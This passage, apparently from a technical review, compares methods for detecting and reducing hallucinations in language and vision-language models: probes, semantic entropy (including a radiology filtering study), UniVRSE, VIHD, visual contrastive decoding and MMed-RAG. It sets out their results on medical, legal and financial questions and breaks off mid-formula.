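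The table shows AUROC, multiplied by 100, for Llama 3.3 70B. The adapted probe also includes small trained additions to the model itself. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words.

| Detector | General questions | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 86.7 | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| Adapted probe | 90.5 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 71.4 | 60.4 | 79.3 |
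| Perplexity | 70.6 | 64.5 | 78.0 |

Both probes did as well on medical questions as on general ones, but semantic entropy dropped 11 points and perplexity dropped 6. The pattern was similar for Llama 3.1 8B, where the simple probe scored 85.4 on general questions and 85.6 on medical ones, while semantic entropy fell from 71.9 to 65.4.

This is a direct comparison with medicine, but it runs in the opposite direction from usual because the probes moved from general to medical text. Obeso and colleagues' training questions already covered medicine and law, among many other topics, so HealthBench tested the probes on unfamiliar medical questions in a different style, not on a new field. The results include no separate score for law.

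Mathematics was a bigger change for the probes, which were trained to detect invented details, but they also distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. On the smaller model, semantic entropy scored 85.2 in mathematics, slightly above the simple probe's 84.5. The mathematics scores are for whole solutions rather than individual details, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

Some of the probes' advantage may come from the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled both the training answers and the general and medical test answers, and details it couldn't confirm counted as hallucinations. A probe could score well by learning to label answers as Claude does, which semantic entropy could not do. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 labels.

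The length of the answers mattered more than the move to medical questions. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 10 points lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. The gap was less than 5 points when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones. A company that moves a detector from exam questions to legal memos would change both the field and the answer length, and might wrongly attribute a drop caused by length to the change of field.

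Probes also work on text that another model has written. In an experiment with five open models, a probe attached to one typically lost only 2 to 4 points when tested on another's answers. A law firm could in principle run answers from a closed system such as ChatGPT through an open model and probe that model's activity, though the experiment covered only open models.

Even the better probe isn't accurate enough to use alone. It caught 71% of the invented details in the medical answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones. It might do worse on errors like the one about *Byrd v. State*, where the statute, the court and the case are all real and only the connection between them is false. Obeso and colleagues name such errors as a main limitation of their method.

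### Vocabulary, places and dates

Specialist terms can mislead a search that relies on similar wording. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who misunderstood the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. In finance, *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (2023) tested small Llama models on expanding financial abbreviations, explaining terms and reporting stock prices. The models sometimes invented answers, and did much better with outside data. A glossary, like the eye-care dictionary in CLARA, might fix many such errors in either field.

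A model needs more than a glossary to report stock prices, because yesterday's price can't be in its training text. In the 2023 test, the model wrote a command to look the price up.

Law has a similar problem with dates and places, but no single lookup solves it. A judgment stays in the database after a higher court overturns it, and a similar case from another state may not apply. Documents that did not legally apply contributed to 23% to 38% of the legal tools' hallucinations, depending on the tool. In one case, Ask Practical Law AI described a test for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the change, and one mentioned it in the title.

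The right answer can also change within weeks. In spring 2024, the same tool answered that the law could stop people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, although the article it cited reported that the appeals court there had ruled against the federal ban on their possessing guns. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, so a test that reused the old reference answer would now mark an up-to-date answer wrong.

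Removing outdated citations is not enough either. Westlaw's answers sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case that carries a warning. If so, lawyers can't easily trace the statements that are most likely to be wrong.

Medical rules also vary by place and change over time, as the Swiss exam question about the toddler with a seizure showed. But a medical search system can often treat an older textbook as broadly reliable, while a legal one has to account for which court decided a case, when, and how later courts treated it.

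### Numbers, long documents and open questions

Financial answers often require a calculation. If a company's revenue rises from $80 million to $92 million, the growth is 12/80, or 15%. A model that finds both figures but divides by 92 instead of 80 will report 13%, and retrieving the annual report again won't help. *FAITH* (2025) tested models on figures from real annual reports and found that smaller open models scored close to zero on calculations with several variables.

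A test that covers both medicine and finance may set a different task in each field. HaluBench, a 2024 collection for checking answers against supplied text, includes both fields. According to *Token-Guard* (2026), HaluBench's financial questions involve documents with tables and bullet points, while one of its medical sets requires an answer of yes, no or maybe. A detector that did worse on the financial part might have done so because of the tables rather than the subject.

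*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) describes PHANTOM, a benchmark built from US company filings, on which detectors also did worse as the surrounding text grew longer. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on similar examples improved detection substantially. Similarly, in the language tests, labelled answers from the target language restored much of a probe's accuracy. Of these financial tests, only the mixed HaluBench collection includes a comparison with medicine.

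Some legal questions have no settled answer, because no court has decided them or because courts disagree. If a model's repeated answers each describe a different line of cases, semantic entropy will be high even though every answer describes a real position. A good answer would explain the disagreement, but it would be marked wrong if the reference answer takes one side. A tool can also present a settled question as unsettled. Lexis+ AI said that one federal appeals court had not settled how to prove retaliation for taking family leave. It cited lower courts, although the appeals court had recently ruled on the question.

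An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) lists ignored exceptions and misapplied discretion among its types of legal hallucination. For example, the legal research tool Ask Practical Law AI correctly explained that US federal courts may admit a dying person's statement about the cause of death, but wrongly added that the rule could in theory apply to any case. It applies only to homicide prosecutions and civil cases. A detector that looks for invented names and citations would miss this error.

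## Semantic entropy, from written questions to medical images

Semantic entropy measures only how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, so in principle it can be applied to X-rays as well as text without any change. Researchers at the university hospital in Aachen tried this with two OpenAI models. Answers that passed the semantic entropy filter were right more often, but the filter helped least on questions about what was wrong with the patient, which is where a radiologist would most want it.

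### How the method works on text

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues at the University of Oxford published the method in *Nature* in 2024. They were after one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. A model confabulates when it makes something up for no particular reason, so it is likely to give a different answer if someone asks again. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a summary by their research group, describes these steps:

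1. Put the question to the model several times, with some randomness. About five answers are enough.
2. Compute how probable the model found each answer, adjusting for length.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Add up the probabilities within each group.
5. Compute the entropy of the groups.

The entropy is

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of the total probability that belongs to group C. Suppose someone asks which organ encephalitis inflames, and the model answers "the brain" (probability 0.5), "it affects the brain" (0.2) and "the liver" (0.3). If every wording counted separately, the entropy would be 1.03, using natural logarithms. Grouping the two answers about the brain lowers it to 0.61. The remaining uncertainty is about the organ, not the phrasing.

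Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that whenever either is true, the other must be too. A small model trained for this task or a general language model can check for entailment.

Semantic entropy can group answers that differ in meaning or separate answers that agree. In one case OATML found, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about encephalitis, although only one of them is right. In another, it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, so a consistent model looked uncertain. Radiology answers could be separated in the same way, because "lobar pneumonia" entails "pneumonia" but not the other way round.

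Discrete semantic entropy is a simpler version that counts answers instead of using their probabilities. If 12 of 15 answers belong to a group, that group's share is 0.8. This version needs only the text of the answers, so outside users can apply it to closed models such as GPT-4o.

### Biomedical questions next to general ones

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, mathematics and biology, with models including GPT-4 and Llama 2. It separated wrong answers from right ones better than the alternatives they tried. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024), which presents a related test, reports results for each of five question sets. It used ten answers per question, and Llama 3 8B graded answers as right or wrong. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) has newer figures for the same five sets. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100.

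| Question set | Llama 2 70B | Falcon 40B | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biology and medicine) | 74 | 85 | 84 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 77 | 79 | 79 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 71 | 78 | 72 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 66 | 66 | 75 |
| SVAMP (mathematics problems) | 62 | 66 | 84 |

Semantic entropy worked as well on written medical questions as on other written questions. BioASQ had the highest score in two of the three columns and the second highest in the other, though with margins of error of 2 to 4 points, some of these differences mean little. The discrete version, which doesn't use the probabilities, scored within about a point of the full one on every set.

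The result may not extend to longer medical answers. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, semantic entropy did worse on these than on longer general answers.

Semantic entropy was not always the best detector. Asking Llama 2 whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 86 on BioASQ, 12 points more than semantic entropy. In the 2026 test, asking scored 79 and semantic entropy scored 84. *Kernel Language Entropy* proposes a method that measures how similar two answers are instead of sorting them into the same group or different ones, so "pneumonia" and "lobar pneumonia" add less to the uncertainty than "pneumonia" and "fracture". This method scored 87 with Llama 2 and 92 with Falcon.

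As with other detectors, the accuracy of the answers that pass depends on how accurate the model was before filtering. *Kernel Language Entropy* also reports the accuracy of the passing answers, averaged over all possible cutoffs. For Llama 2 with semantic entropy, this average was 90% on BioASQ and 47% on Natural Questions, although the two AUROCs were only 3 points apart.

Semantic entropy shares a limitation with all methods that rely on repeated sampling. Farquhar, one of its inventors, said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

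### Fifteen answers about each scan

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, used the text method almost unchanged. They gave GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025), both much weaker than today's best models, 706 questions about medical images. Each model answered every question 15 times at a temperature of 1.0, then compared its answers in pairs and grouped those that entailed each other.

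To measure accuracy, the researchers generated one more answer at a temperature of 0.1. A medical student trained by two senior radiologists checked these answers and referred uncertain cases to the radiologists.

The questions came from two sources. VQA-Med 2019 has 500 images from a teaching archive, with equal numbers of questions about the kind of scan, the plane of the image, the organ shown and the abnormality. The other 206 images are CT and MRI scans, X-rays and angiograms (images of blood vessels) from routine care, and the model had to give the diagnosis for each. These 206 first appeared in *Revolution or risk?*, a study of the older GPT-4V.

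Wienholt and colleagues computed the entropy with base-10 logarithms. If the 15 answers fall into groups of 12, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07, and the entropy is

0.80 × 0.097 + 0.13 × 0.875 + 0.07 × 1.176 ≈ 0.27

Groups of 9, 4 and 2 give an entropy of 0.13 + 0.15 + 0.12 ≈ 0.40, calculated from unrounded shares. The researchers tried cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.6 and withheld every answer whose entropy was above the cutoff. At 0.3, they would keep the answer to a question with groups of 12, 2 and 1 but withhold the answer to one with groups of 9, 4 and 2.

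These cutoffs allow more disagreement between answers than they seem to. If a model gave one diagnosis nine times and a contradictory one six times, the entropy would be 0.29, which passes even the stricter cutoff. Answers split into groups of 4, 4, 4 and 3 would pass the 0.6 cutoff. Entropy also depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the groups of 12, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.63, so a hospital that copied the 0.3 cutoff into software using natural logarithms would reject far more questions than the Aachen team did.

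The table gives the share of correct answers and the number of questions answered.

| Questions and model | No filter | Cutoff 0.6 | Cutoff 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med, GPT-4o | 59.0% of 500 | 72.2% of 392 | 79.0% of 305 |
| VQA-Med, GPT-4.1 | 63.2% of 500 | 69.4% of 447 | 76.1% of 373 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4o | 34.0% of 206 | 43.0% of 107 | 48.3% of 29 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4.1 | 34.5% of 206 | 38.0% of 179 | 45.2% of 126 |
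| All, GPT-4o | 51.7% of 706 | 65.9% of 499* | 76.3% of 334 |
| All, GPT-4.1 | 54.8% of 706 | 60.4% of 626 | 68.3% of 499* |

The two figures with an asterisk are slightly higher than the published ones, which look like misprints. The article gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at the 0.3 cutoff, but its results for the separate sets imply 284 correct answers out of 373 and 57 out of 126, or 341 out of 499 (68.3%) in total. For GPT-4o at 0.6 it gives 62.9%, while the separate sets give 329 out of 499, or 65.9%. The gains in the same table, 13.5 and 14.2 points, also fit the recomputed figures rather than the printed ones. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) repeat both printed figures in the journal version, including 63.8% in its abstract.

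GPT-4o's accuracy rose sharply, from 51.7% to 76.3%, but its coverage, the share of questions still answered, also fell sharply. The filter withheld 262 of GPT-4o's 341 wrong answers, but also 110 of its 365 right ones. With GPT-4.1, it withheld 161 of 319 wrong answers and 46 of 387 right ones.

### Much of the gain came from dropping one type of question

The next table covers VQA-Med by question type. Each type had 125 questions, and the numbers in brackets are how many each model still answered at the 0.3 cutoff.

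| Question about | GPT-4o, no filter | GPT-4o, filtered | GPT-4.1, no filter | GPT-4.1, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of scan | 81.6% | 84.2% (114) | 83.2% | 85.2% (115) |
| Plane | 71.2% | 79.0% (105) | 76.0% | 77.8% (117) |
| Organ | 69.6% | 77.3% (75) | 80.8% | 83.6% (110) |
| Abnormality | 13.6% | 36.4% (11) | 12.8% | 9.7% (31) |

GPT-4o's overall accuracy on VQA-Med rose by 20 points, although accuracy within the three easier question types rose by only 2 to 8. The overall gain was larger mainly because the filter rejected 114 of the 125 abnormality questions, which GPT-4o nearly always got wrong. This change in the mix of questions would have raised overall accuracy by 13.6 points even if accuracy within each type had stayed the same. For GPT-4.1, the change in mix accounts for about 11 of the 12.9 points gained.

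Refusing every abnormality question and answering the rest would have worked nearly as well as semantic entropy. GPT-4o would have got 74.1% of 375 questions right, compared with 72.2% of 392 at the looser cutoff. GPT-4.1 would have got 80.0% of 375 right, compared with 76.1% of 373 at the stricter cutoff. The comparison slightly favours the simpler rule, because nobody would have known in advance which type of question to refuse. Still, a filter that mostly separates hard types of question from easy ones is less useful than one that separates right answers from wrong ones within a type.

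With the filter, GPT-4.1's accuracy on abnormality questions fell from 12.8% to 9.7%. The filter kept the 31 questions that the model answered consistently, and it is worrying that 28 of those answers were wrong. The drop in accuracy is too small to matter, since 31 questions picked at random would have included about four right answers instead of three. At the looser cutoff, the model answered 75 questions and got 12 right. GPT-4o did better, with 4 right out of 11, but 11 questions are far too few to rely on.

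Older models had the same uneven abilities. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, when GPT-4V was tested on 230 emergency images, it usually recognised the kind of scan but identified the disease in only 35.2% of them.

The diagnostic images are closer to clinical work, and the filter left even less to use there. At the stricter cutoff, GPT-4o answered 29 of 206 questions and got about half of those right. On CT scans it answered five questions and got one right. Wienholt and colleagues had also chosen the most informative slice of each scan by hand, so they call their results a best case.

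### Why a model can be consistent about an image it barely uses

A vision-language model receives the same picture and question for each of its 15 answers, so the only randomness is in how it picks words. If the wording of the question makes one answer very likely, the model may give that answer every time, whatever the picture shows. In one published example, GPT-4o answered "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of zero and was wrong.

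Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *VIHD*, describe this as reliance on linguistic priors, meaning patterns learned from text. A model trained on thousands of radiology reports can produce a common, plausible finding without using the image. Text-only models have such priors too, but with image questions the prompt contains the evidence that should correct them, and that evidence has little effect on the answer.

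There is reasonable evidence that models do this. The chest X-ray systems that Lotfinia and colleagues tested often kept the same answer after the image was swapped. *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo* reports that the model did no better with images than without them on a Japanese radiology board examination. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that, on the 206 images that the Aachen team later reused, GPT-4V gave the correct diagnosis first in 8.3% of cases from the image alone and 29.1% with a description of the patient. The model also described findings that weren't in the image 258 times in 412 responses. The gain from the description means that most of the correct diagnoses depended on text, though this is not a fault in itself, because radiologists use the patient's history too.

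A model might also use the image but interpret it too confidently. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, argue that the numbers representing an ambiguous image can commit the model to one interpretation before it starts to answer. Its sampled answers then agree, and semantic entropy comes out too low. Judging by the answers alone, this looks the same as ignoring the image.

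Huy and colleagues found that when the question is reworded to get more varied answers, the variation mostly reflects the wording, so it again gives little information about the image. Their method keeps the question fixed and makes small changes to the image. If the answers vary widely, the original reading was unstable. They tested the method on five models and five sets of image questions and report better results than earlier methods.

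### UniVRSE: comparing with a distorted image

Liao and colleagues (2025) adapted semantic entropy to medical images, first as vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE) and later in an extended version called UniVRSE. The model answers the question several times with the original image and several times with a badly distorted copy. Answers to the distorted copy show what the model would say with little usable visual evidence, so the method discounts whatever the two sets of answers have in common.

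Chen and colleagues use the same kind of contrast in part of their method, and write it as

Q = softmax((1 + α)P − αP′)

P is each group's share of the normal answers, and P′ is its share of the answers produced when the visual evidence is disturbed. The softmax function turns the results back into positive shares that add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the contrast. The final score is the entropy of Q.

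Suppose a model answers a question about an X-ray ten times, saying "pneumonia" nine times and "normal" once. Plain semantic entropy is 0.33, using natural logarithms, whether or not the answers depended on the lungs in the image. The table shows two invented cases with α = 1.

| | Answer depends on the image | Answer ignores the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original image: pneumonia / normal | 9 / 1 | 9 / 1 |
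| Distorted image: pneumonia / normal | 1 / 9 | 9 / 1 |
| Shares after the contrast | 92% / 8% | 69% / 31% |
| Plain semantic entropy | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Entropy after the contrast | 0.29 | 0.62 |

The contrast distinguishes between two models that plain semantic entropy can't tell apart, but it only works if the answers vary at least a little. If the model answers "pneumonia" every time for both images, all the answers fall into one group with a 100% share, and the formula still gives an entropy of zero. The method would therefore miss the most persistent errors, in which a model repeats the same false finding regardless of the picture.

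In Liao and colleagues' tests, UniVRSE nearly always had the highest AUROC. The exception was MedGemma on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, a set of chest X-ray questions, where UniVRSE scored 52.0 and a competing method scored 52.4. Both scores are close to the 50 expected from guessing, so even the redesigned method is of little use for some models and questions.

### VIHD: hiding what the model looks at

Distorting a whole image is a blunt tool, since it can destroy the relevant shadow on a lung or leave it largely intact. VIHD (visual intervention-based hallucination detection) instead hides the parts of the image that the model is using as it writes. It works in three stages:

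1. It measures how much attention each layer of the model pays to the image and selects the consecutive half of the layers that pays the most.
2. In those layers, it hides the 10% of image tokens with the highest attention each time the model writes a word. The model gives ten answers this way and ten normally.
3. It groups all the answers and compares the two sets. If they are very similar, it averages them. If they differ, it applies the contrast described above. It then computes the entropy.

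The averaging is meant to account for easy questions. A model should still identify a scan as an MRI when a tenth of the image is hidden, so similar answers to such a question don't indicate that the model isn't using the image.

Chen and colleagues tested plain semantic entropy, VASE and VIHD on two open medical models, Hulu-4B and Lingshu-7B. These are the AUROCs, multiplied by 100, for all questions in three sets.

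| Model and question set | Plain semantic entropy | VASE | VIHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-4B, VQA-RAD | 49.5 | 66.2 | 78.2 |
| Hulu-4B, SLAKE | 49.3 | 70.3 | 78.9 |
| Hulu-4B, VQA-Med 2019 | 47.4 | 73.0 | 78.1 |
| Lingshu-7B, VQA-RAD | 50.9 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Lingshu-7B, SLAKE | 52.5 | 70.6 | 73.0 |
| Lingshu-7B, VQA-Med 2019 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

Plain semantic entropy was no better than guessing with Hulu-4B and barely better with Lingshu-7B. VASE and VIHD, which both disturb the visual evidence, improved on it by 15 to 30 points. VIHD outperformed VASE every time, by 2 to 12 points.

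Most of VIHD's improvement came from hiding parts of the image. With Hulu-4B on VQA-Med, entropy computed from the answers to partly hidden images already scored 74.8. Combining these answers with the normal ones raised the score to 76.6, and choosing the layers raised it to 78.1. On VQA-RAD, combining the answers mattered more, raising the score from 67.9 to 76.3. Hiding the tokens with the most attention also scored about 7 points higher than hiding random ones, which supports the idea that the method tests what the model relies on. The researchers compared settings on VQA-RAD, one of the three test sets, so the scores there may be slightly too high.

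### Does plain semantic entropy really fail on images?

The low scores in the first column don't fit well with other results. Plain semantic entropy scored 49 and 51 on VQA-RAD here, but 72 to 79 on the same set in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

The Aachen results show the same pattern. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered the 500 questions in VQA-Med 2019, and the published counts are enough to estimate a rough AUROC for each model. At the stricter cutoff, for example, the filter flagged 69% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. Drawing straight lines through the results at the two cutoffs gives an AUROC of about 78 for GPT-4o and 72 for GPT-4.1, compared with 47 for Hulu-4B and 54 for Lingshu-7B on the same questions.

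So images alone don't make the method fail. A likely reason it did poorly with the small medical models is that they hardly varied their answers. RadFlag, another detector based on repeated answers, had an AUROC of exactly 50.00 with Hulu-4B on all three sets, as it would if it gave every answer the same score. Averaging the probabilities of Hulu-4B's words gave AUROCs of 59 to 68, so those probabilities did reflect the model's uncertainty, but that uncertainty apparently seldom led to an answer with a different meaning. Medical training on short, fixed answers could have this effect, though nobody has tested that here.

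The studies also label wrong answers differently. People checked the answers in the Aachen study, while Chen and colleagues used an automatic scorer, GREEN, and counted any answer with less than a perfect score as a hallucination. Liao and colleagues introduced their own scorer, ALFA. An AUROC can change considerably with the definition of a wrong answer, so gains over plain semantic entropy within one study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies. It would help to run UniVRSE on the Aachen questions with the same labels, particularly on the 28 abnormality questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong.

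### Cutoffs, coverage and cost

The repeated answers, the grouping and the entropy formula were unchanged from text to images, but the same cutoff gave different results even for two models from the same company. With a cutoff of 0.3, GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions and GPT-4.1 answered 71%, because GPT-4.1's answers varied less. However, a larger share of the answers that passed were wrong for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4o. Wienholt and colleagues therefore recommend setting the cutoff separately for each model and each clinical use, on questions kept aside. They suggest a strict cutoff for help with diagnosis and a looser one where a person reviews the output anyway.

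The source of the variation needs to be redesigned. Repeating the question produces enough variation when a model is guessing, but not when a learned tendency or an overconfident reading of the image leads to the same answer each time. UniVRSE's distorted images could in principle work with a closed model, because users control which image they send. VIHD hides tokens inside the model, so a hospital could use it only with an open model that it runs itself.

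The Aachen team put the filter's cost at about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o. The 15 answers cost $0.11 and the comparisons cost $0.61, because checking every pair in both directions takes 15 × 14 = 210 calls. One ordinary answer costs less than a cent, so the filter multiplies the cost by almost 100. OATML had estimated a factor of about ten for text, and the difference comes mostly from the number of answers. Five answers need at most 20 comparisons, which would cut the Aachen cost to roughly $0.09, or 13 times that of a single answer. The cutoff would then need resetting again, because the highest possible entropy falls from 1.18 to 0.70.

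Time is less of a problem, at least on a company's servers, because the calls can run in parallel. The whole procedure took about 6 seconds, twice as long as a single call. VIHD took 11.6 seconds per question on one high-end graphics processor, and VASE took about the same.

For a radiology department, losing so many answers probably matters more than the 72 cents. The filter withholds nine in ten of GPT-4o's answers about abnormalities, so radiologists would have to read those images unaided, and most of the remaining answers are still wrong. Wienholt and colleagues also suggest that doctors might trust an answer more because it had passed a filter. They did not test this and call for studies with radiologists.

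## Reducing hallucination in answers about medical images

A filter can withhold a doubtful answer about a scan, but a better answer would help a radiologist more. Many methods for improving answers about images were first tried on everyday photographs. In *MedHEval*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested seven existing methods on questions about medical images and found that they helped little, especially when the model lacked medical knowledge or overlooked the patient's history.

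### Three causes of a false answer

Chang and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models, both general and medical, on questions with fixed answers and questions with free-text answers. They sorted hallucinations by cause. Suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid around the left lung:

- In a visual misinterpretation, the model reports that there is no fluid, or puts it on the right.
- In a knowledge deficiency, the model sees the fluid but gets the medicine wrong, for example by naming a disease that doesn't cause it.
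- In a context misalignment, the model ignores what it knows about the patient. It might call the fluid new when the record mentions the same finding a month earlier.

The models struggled with all three kinds of error. Visual contrastive decoding, one of the seven methods, makes the model rely more on the picture, so weak results on the second and third kinds are not surprising for methods like it. The picture doesn't contain the causes of fluid around a lung or last month's record. Retrieval could supply the missing medical knowledge, and a better summary of the patient's record could supply the context. A hospital would therefore need to know which kind of error its model makes before choosing a remedy.

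### How visual contrastive decoding works

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) comes from Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. It needs no extra training. Each time the model is about to write a word, it scores every candidate twice, once with the real image and once with a copy covered in random noise. The method amplifies the first set of scores and subtracts the second:

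p(y) = softmax[(1 + α) · s(y | real image) − α · s(y | distorted image)]

Here, s is the model's raw score for the word y. Leng and colleagues used α = 1. UniVRSE and VIHD apply the same kind of contrast to groups of whole answers, and α again sets its strength.

Leng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture of a black banana. As they add noise to the picture, the model becomes more likely to answer "yellow" or "green", because bananas in its training text are usually those colours. The noisy copy therefore shows what the model would write based on its training text rather than the picture. The table gives invented scores for this case and for a faint nodule (a small round spot) on a chest X-ray, with α = 1.

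| Word | Score, real image | Score, distorted image | Score after VCD | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black (true) | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 45% | 73% |
| yellow | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 55% | 27% |
| nodule (true) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 45% | 31% |
| clear | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 55% | 69% |

For "black", the score is 2 × 1.8 − 0.8 = 2.8. VCD corrects the banana's colour but makes the model more likely to miss the nodule. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *CONCOR* that the method helps only if distortion lowers the true word's score by more than the false word's. Noise lowered the score for "black" by a full point and left the score for "yellow" unchanged, but it lowered the score for "clear" by more than the score for "nodule".

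The second pattern may be more common on scans. When noise hides a large object such as a banana, the model can fall back on a strong learned association. A faint nodule covers few pixels, so the model may barely detect it even without noise, and adding noise then changes little. The answer "clear", however, may depend on the whole lung looking smooth, which noise destroys. Nobody seems to have measured this directly on scans, but *Anatomical Region-Guided Contrastive Decoding* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that methods like VCD apply an untargeted correction to the whole image and can be unreliable in clinical use. Its own method uses an outline of the relevant body part to direct the contrast.

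VCD also discards any word whose probability with the real image is less than a tenth of the most likely word's. Without this rule, called the plausibility constraint, the subtraction could promote a nonsensical word just because the noisy image made it even less likely.

### Gains on photographs

Leng and colleagues tested three models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a photograph contains a chair. Accuracy rose by up to 5.8 points. With LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, it rose from 83.3% to 87.7% when the absent objects in the questions were chosen at random, but only from 79.0% to 80.9% when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. In that harder setting, the model answered "yes" more often, so it recognised 83% of the objects that were present, up from 73%, but only 79% of its "yes" answers were right, down from 83%.

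Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that this readiness explains much of the improvement. The models they tested answered "no" too often on most of the photographs, and even more often on noisy copies, so subtracting the noisy scores pushed the answers towards "yes". On one set of photographs, half of the correct answers were "yes", but LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to only 39% of the questions. VCD raised its accuracy on that set from 87.1% to 88.6%, while changing close calls to "yes", without using a second image, gave 89.6%. On another set, where the model already answered "yes" to 54% of the questions, VCD lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

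The plausibility constraint accounts for another part of the gain. When asked whether a photograph contained a mobile phone, LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. If the model picks words at random according to these probabilities, it will wrongly answer "yes" about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "yes" because it is less than a tenth as likely as "no", so the model always answers this question correctly. Yin and colleagues applied the constraint without any contrast and write that it accounts for nearly all of the gains. In their own results, however, the constraint alone produced about 70% of VCD's improvement, averaged over three models and three kinds of question.

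Some versions of the contrast seem to help the model distinguish present objects from absent ones, rather than just making it say "yes" more or less often. Chen and colleagues counted "yes" answers separately for present and absent objects. AvisC, which builds its contrast from the model's attention to different parts of the image, raised the rate for present objects from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the rate for absent ones from 8.1% to 7.0%. VCD raised both rates, to 76.6% and 10.4%, so overall accuracy stayed at 83.1%.

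Making a model answer "yes" more often could be harmful when it reads chest X-rays. *HalluCXR* (2026) collected 15,408 outputs from six vision-language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that five of the six reported nonexistent abnormalities on normal chest X-rays with near-perfect confidence. Such models need to answer "yes" less often. Whether VCD would also make a medical model answer "yes" more often depends on how that model responds to a noisy scan.

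### The same methods on scans, eyes and tissue slides

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed figures for VCD on medical images in *MMed-RAG*, where they compare it with their own retrieval method. They tested LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had written from medical reports and captions. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most probable word. DoLa contrasts layers of the network instead of images, and OPERA discourages the model from relying too much on a few words it has already written.

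| Images and question set | Original | Greedy | DoLa | OPERA | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, IU-Xray | 75.5% | 76.9% | 78.0% | 70.6% | 69.0% |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 75.8% | 78.3% | 81.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% |
| Eyes, Harvard-FairVLMed | 63.0% | 82.5% | 76.9% | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| Tissue slides, Quilt-1M | 62.8% | 64.7% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Tissue slides, PMC-OA | 59.3% | 58.6% | 57.7% | 55.3% | 55.1% |

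VCD and OPERA each lowered accuracy on four of the five sets, by 1 to 6 points. Both helped on the eye images, but much less than greedy word choice did. DoLa, the only one of the three developed for text, was the only one that helped on both sets of X-rays.

This is fairly strong evidence that VCD's gains on photographs don't carry over to medical images, though it comes from a single small model and from researchers who were proposing a competing method. They may not have tuned VCD's noise and strength for scans. *VGS-Decoding* (2026) also found that existing methods often fail on medical image questions. It proposes another way to change how a model chooses words, designed specifically for medicine, and reports consistent improvements with three medical models on two question sets.

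Distorted images worked well for detecting hallucinations in the previous section but badly for reducing them here. Detection is easier because it only requires finding that an answer hardly depends on the image. VCD also has to move the model towards the right answer, and if the model has not recognised the nodule, there may be no useful signal to amplify.

In the eye results, greedy word choice alone raised accuracy by almost 20 points. A researcher who used only the original setting as a baseline could therefore credit a new method with a gain that greedy word choice would have produced by itself.

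### MMed-RAG: retrieving other patients' reports

MMed-RAG uses the image to find reports that describe similar images, whereas retrieval for text questions looks for passages about a disease. Xia and colleagues designed it for three kinds of image, and it works in two steps before the model answers.

First, a small classifier identifies the image as a radiology scan, an eye image or a tissue slide, and passes it to a separate search system for that type of image. Each search system ranks stored reports by their similarity to the new image. It was trained to match images with their reports using contrastive training, which CCL-XCoT applied to sentences and their translations.

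Second, MMed-RAG decides how many reports to keep. It compares each similarity score with the next and stops at the first sharp drop, where

log(Sᵢ / Sᵢ₊₁) > γ

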